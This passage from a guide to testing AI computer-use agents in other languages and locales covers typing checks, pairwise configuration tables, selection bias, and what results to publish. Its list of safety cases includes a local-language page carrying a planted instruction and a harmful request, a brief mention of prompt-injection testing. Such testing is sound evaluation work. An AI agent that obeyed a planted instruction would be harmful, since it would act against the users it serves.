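- "Işık", for the Turkish letters
- 中野, for characters without their own keys
- `print("a")`, for dead keys and unwanted conversion
- an Arabic word followed by 555-1234, for the stored order of the digits

The evaluator should enter each string in every kind of field the agent will use, such as a web form, a spreadsheet cell and a remote desktop. Twenty strings, four kinds of field and three methods of text entry make 240 checks, none of which requires paying for a model.

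The program has to read the stored text instead of a screenshot, and it should ignore invisible direction marks when they don't affect the task.

### Change one setting at a time

Next, the evaluator takes tasks that the agent passes in English, because a task it already fails can't show a drop in performance. The evaluator reruns them with only the instruction language changed, then with only the interface language changed, and so on.

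Most systems let testers simulate another locale. Apple's *Testing localizations when running your app* explains how to set an app's language and region separately, and notes that data won't use regional formats unless the region changes, so an app with German menus can still show US dates. According to Microsoft's *Choose a test platform for globalization testing*, testers can simulate many locales on one Windows machine. But a localized copy of Windows may have different folder names, account names and fonts, so a final check on one is worthwhile.

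Choosing tasks by their English results can make language appear to affect performance when it doesn't. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, in either English or Japanese. It passes about 80 in English, and the evaluator keeps only those for the Japanese test. The agent will pass about 64 of them in Japanese, and the other 16 or so will look like failures caused by the language. To avoid this, the evaluator should run the chosen tasks again in English and compare the Japanese results with that second run.

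An agent that does well when one setting changes may still do poorly when everything changes. In *SEATauBench*, agents that call software tools succeeded on 62% of attempts in English and 61% when only the conversation was in another language. They succeeded on 51% when everything was localized, so a company that translated only the conversation in its tests would have missed most of the drop.

### Nine combinations instead of 81

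Suppose a company wants to test an agent for Arabic and Japanese users. It varies the instruction language, the interface language, the method of text entry and the regional formats, with three choices for each. That gives $3^4 = 81$ combinations, but nine are enough to include every pair of choices at least once:

| Run | Instructions | Interface | Text entry | Formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | English | Paste | US |
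| 2 | English | Arabic | Keys, IME off | German |
| 3 | English | Japanese | Keys, IME on | Thai |
| 4 | Arabic | English | Keys, IME off | Thai |
| 5 | Arabic | Arabic | Keys, IME on | US |
| 6 | Arabic | Japanese | Paste | German |
| 7 | Japanese | English | Keys, IME on | German |
| 8 | Japanese | Arabic | Paste | Thai |
| 9 | Japanese | Japanese | Keys, IME off | US |

The IME is Japanese in every case. German formats test the decimal comma, and Thai formats test the Buddhist calendar. The agent enters only Latin letters and digits, such as product codes, because key presses through a Japanese IME couldn't produce Arabic text.

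The four settings form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of choices, for a total of 54. Each run covers six of these combinations, so covering all 54 takes at least nine runs.

Running 50 tasks three times each takes 1,350 attempts for the nine combinations and 12,150 for all 81. In Aggarwal and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra averaged 127 seconds per task when it could batch actions. At that speed, one machine would need about 48 hours for the nine combinations and 429 for all 81.

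Changing one setting at a time adds eight combinations, because Run 1 already covers the English baseline. The two stages together take 17 combinations and 2,550 attempts, or about 90 hours. At an assumed $1 per attempt, they would cost $2,550. Fifty tasks are enough to expose a serious breakdown, but measuring a five-point gap would take hundreds.

The nine runs miss many faults that need three settings at once, because they include only 36 of the 108 possible three-setting combinations. For example, Japanese instructions, a Japanese interface and an active IME never appear together, although many people in Japan work this way. An agent might switch off the IME when either the request or the menus are in English, but leave it on when both are in Japanese. Run 3 has English instructions, Run 7 has English menus and Run 9 has the IME off, so none of them would catch the problem. The company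 should therefore add a run for each market with that market's normal settings.

A tester using this table could also mistake the cause of a difference in success rates. The instruction and interface languages match in Runs 1, 5 and 9, which are also the three runs with US formats. If matching languages raised the success rate by six points, US formats would appear to be six points better than the others even if formats had no effect.

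The nine runs are therefore useful for finding combinations that fail, but poor for explaining why they fail. If Run 7 goes badly, the evaluator should repeat it, changing one setting at a time back to its English value.

### Native-speaker tasks and safety cases

After these tests, native speakers should write tasks they would give the agent, using their own software and normal settings. These tasks show whether the agent is useful for their work, but they can't measure the gap between its performance in English and in the new locale because they have no English equivalent.

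Failed runs need careful review before any are repeated. In their coding benchmark, Kim and colleagues inspected failures and repeated runs affected by crashes, service errors or harness faults, which is sensible for comparing models. But for a company deciding whether to use an agent in Japan, a harness that can't type Japanese is part of the product, and the failures it causes should count. The only good reason to repeat a run is a random fault that could equally occur in English.

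Safety cases come last, once the agent can get as far as the risky step. Using test accounts and files, they should include:

- a mirrored dialog with Cancel and Delete buttons
- a request to draft a message without sending it, with the IME on
- a payment with a decimal comma
- a harmful request in the local language
- a page in the local language with a planted instruction

For each attempt, the evaluator should record whether the agent acted safely, acted unsafely or never reached the risk. Small tests can't rule out rare unsafe actions. If $n$ independent attempts all reach the risk and none is unsafe, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the true rate of unsafe attempts is roughly $3/n$. That limit is about 10% after 30 safe attempts and about 1% after 300.

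### What to publish

Other teams can interpret a score only if they know the conditions behind it. This is an invented example of the details an evaluator should publish:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Locale | Windows and Excel in Japanese, with Japan as the region |
| Keyboard | Japanese layout, with the IME in hiragana mode at the start |
| Text entry | Paste, or simulated keys if a field blocks pasting |
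| Screen information | Screenshots only |
| Checker | Accepts Japanese and English sheet names |
| Translation | Machine translation, with native-speaker review of every task |
| English result | 47 of 50 tasks (94%), 95% interval 84% to 98% |
| Japanese result | 41 of 50 tasks (82%), 95% interval 69% to 90% |
| English gap | −12 points, 95% interval −24 to 0 |
| Changed outcomes | 8 tasks passed only in English, 2 only in Japanese |

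The keyboard and text-entry details help other teams judge whether the 12-point gap could come from the harness. The wide interval shows that the size of the gap is still very uncertain after 50 tasks. If the evaluator tests several languages, each needs its own result, because an average could hide a language in which the agent hardly works.

### Is testing every locale too expensive?

A company that sells software in 40 countries probably can't repeat all of these tests in each one. But many of them concern features that locales share. A mirroring fault found in Arabic is likely to affect Hebrew and Persian too, and a decimal comma test is relevant to much of Europe. The company could run the typing checks everywhere, since they cost so little, and spend most of its budget for native speakers on the markets where the agent has many users or can do serious damage.

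An agent's language ability in one locale is harder to infer from its results in another. In the fully localized version of *SEATauBench*, agents succeeded on 45% of attempts in Thai, 51% in Filipino and Indonesian, 52% in Vietnamese and 58% in Chinese. Script doesn't explain that order, since Chinese scored higher than the three languages that use Latin letters. So a good result in Arabic is weak evidence of how well the same model will work in Urdu.

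If a company can't afford tests by native speakers, it can label the locale as untested and make the agent ask the user before it pays, deletes or sends anything. The harness should show that question in a translation checked by a native speaker, because the model might write its own in English.
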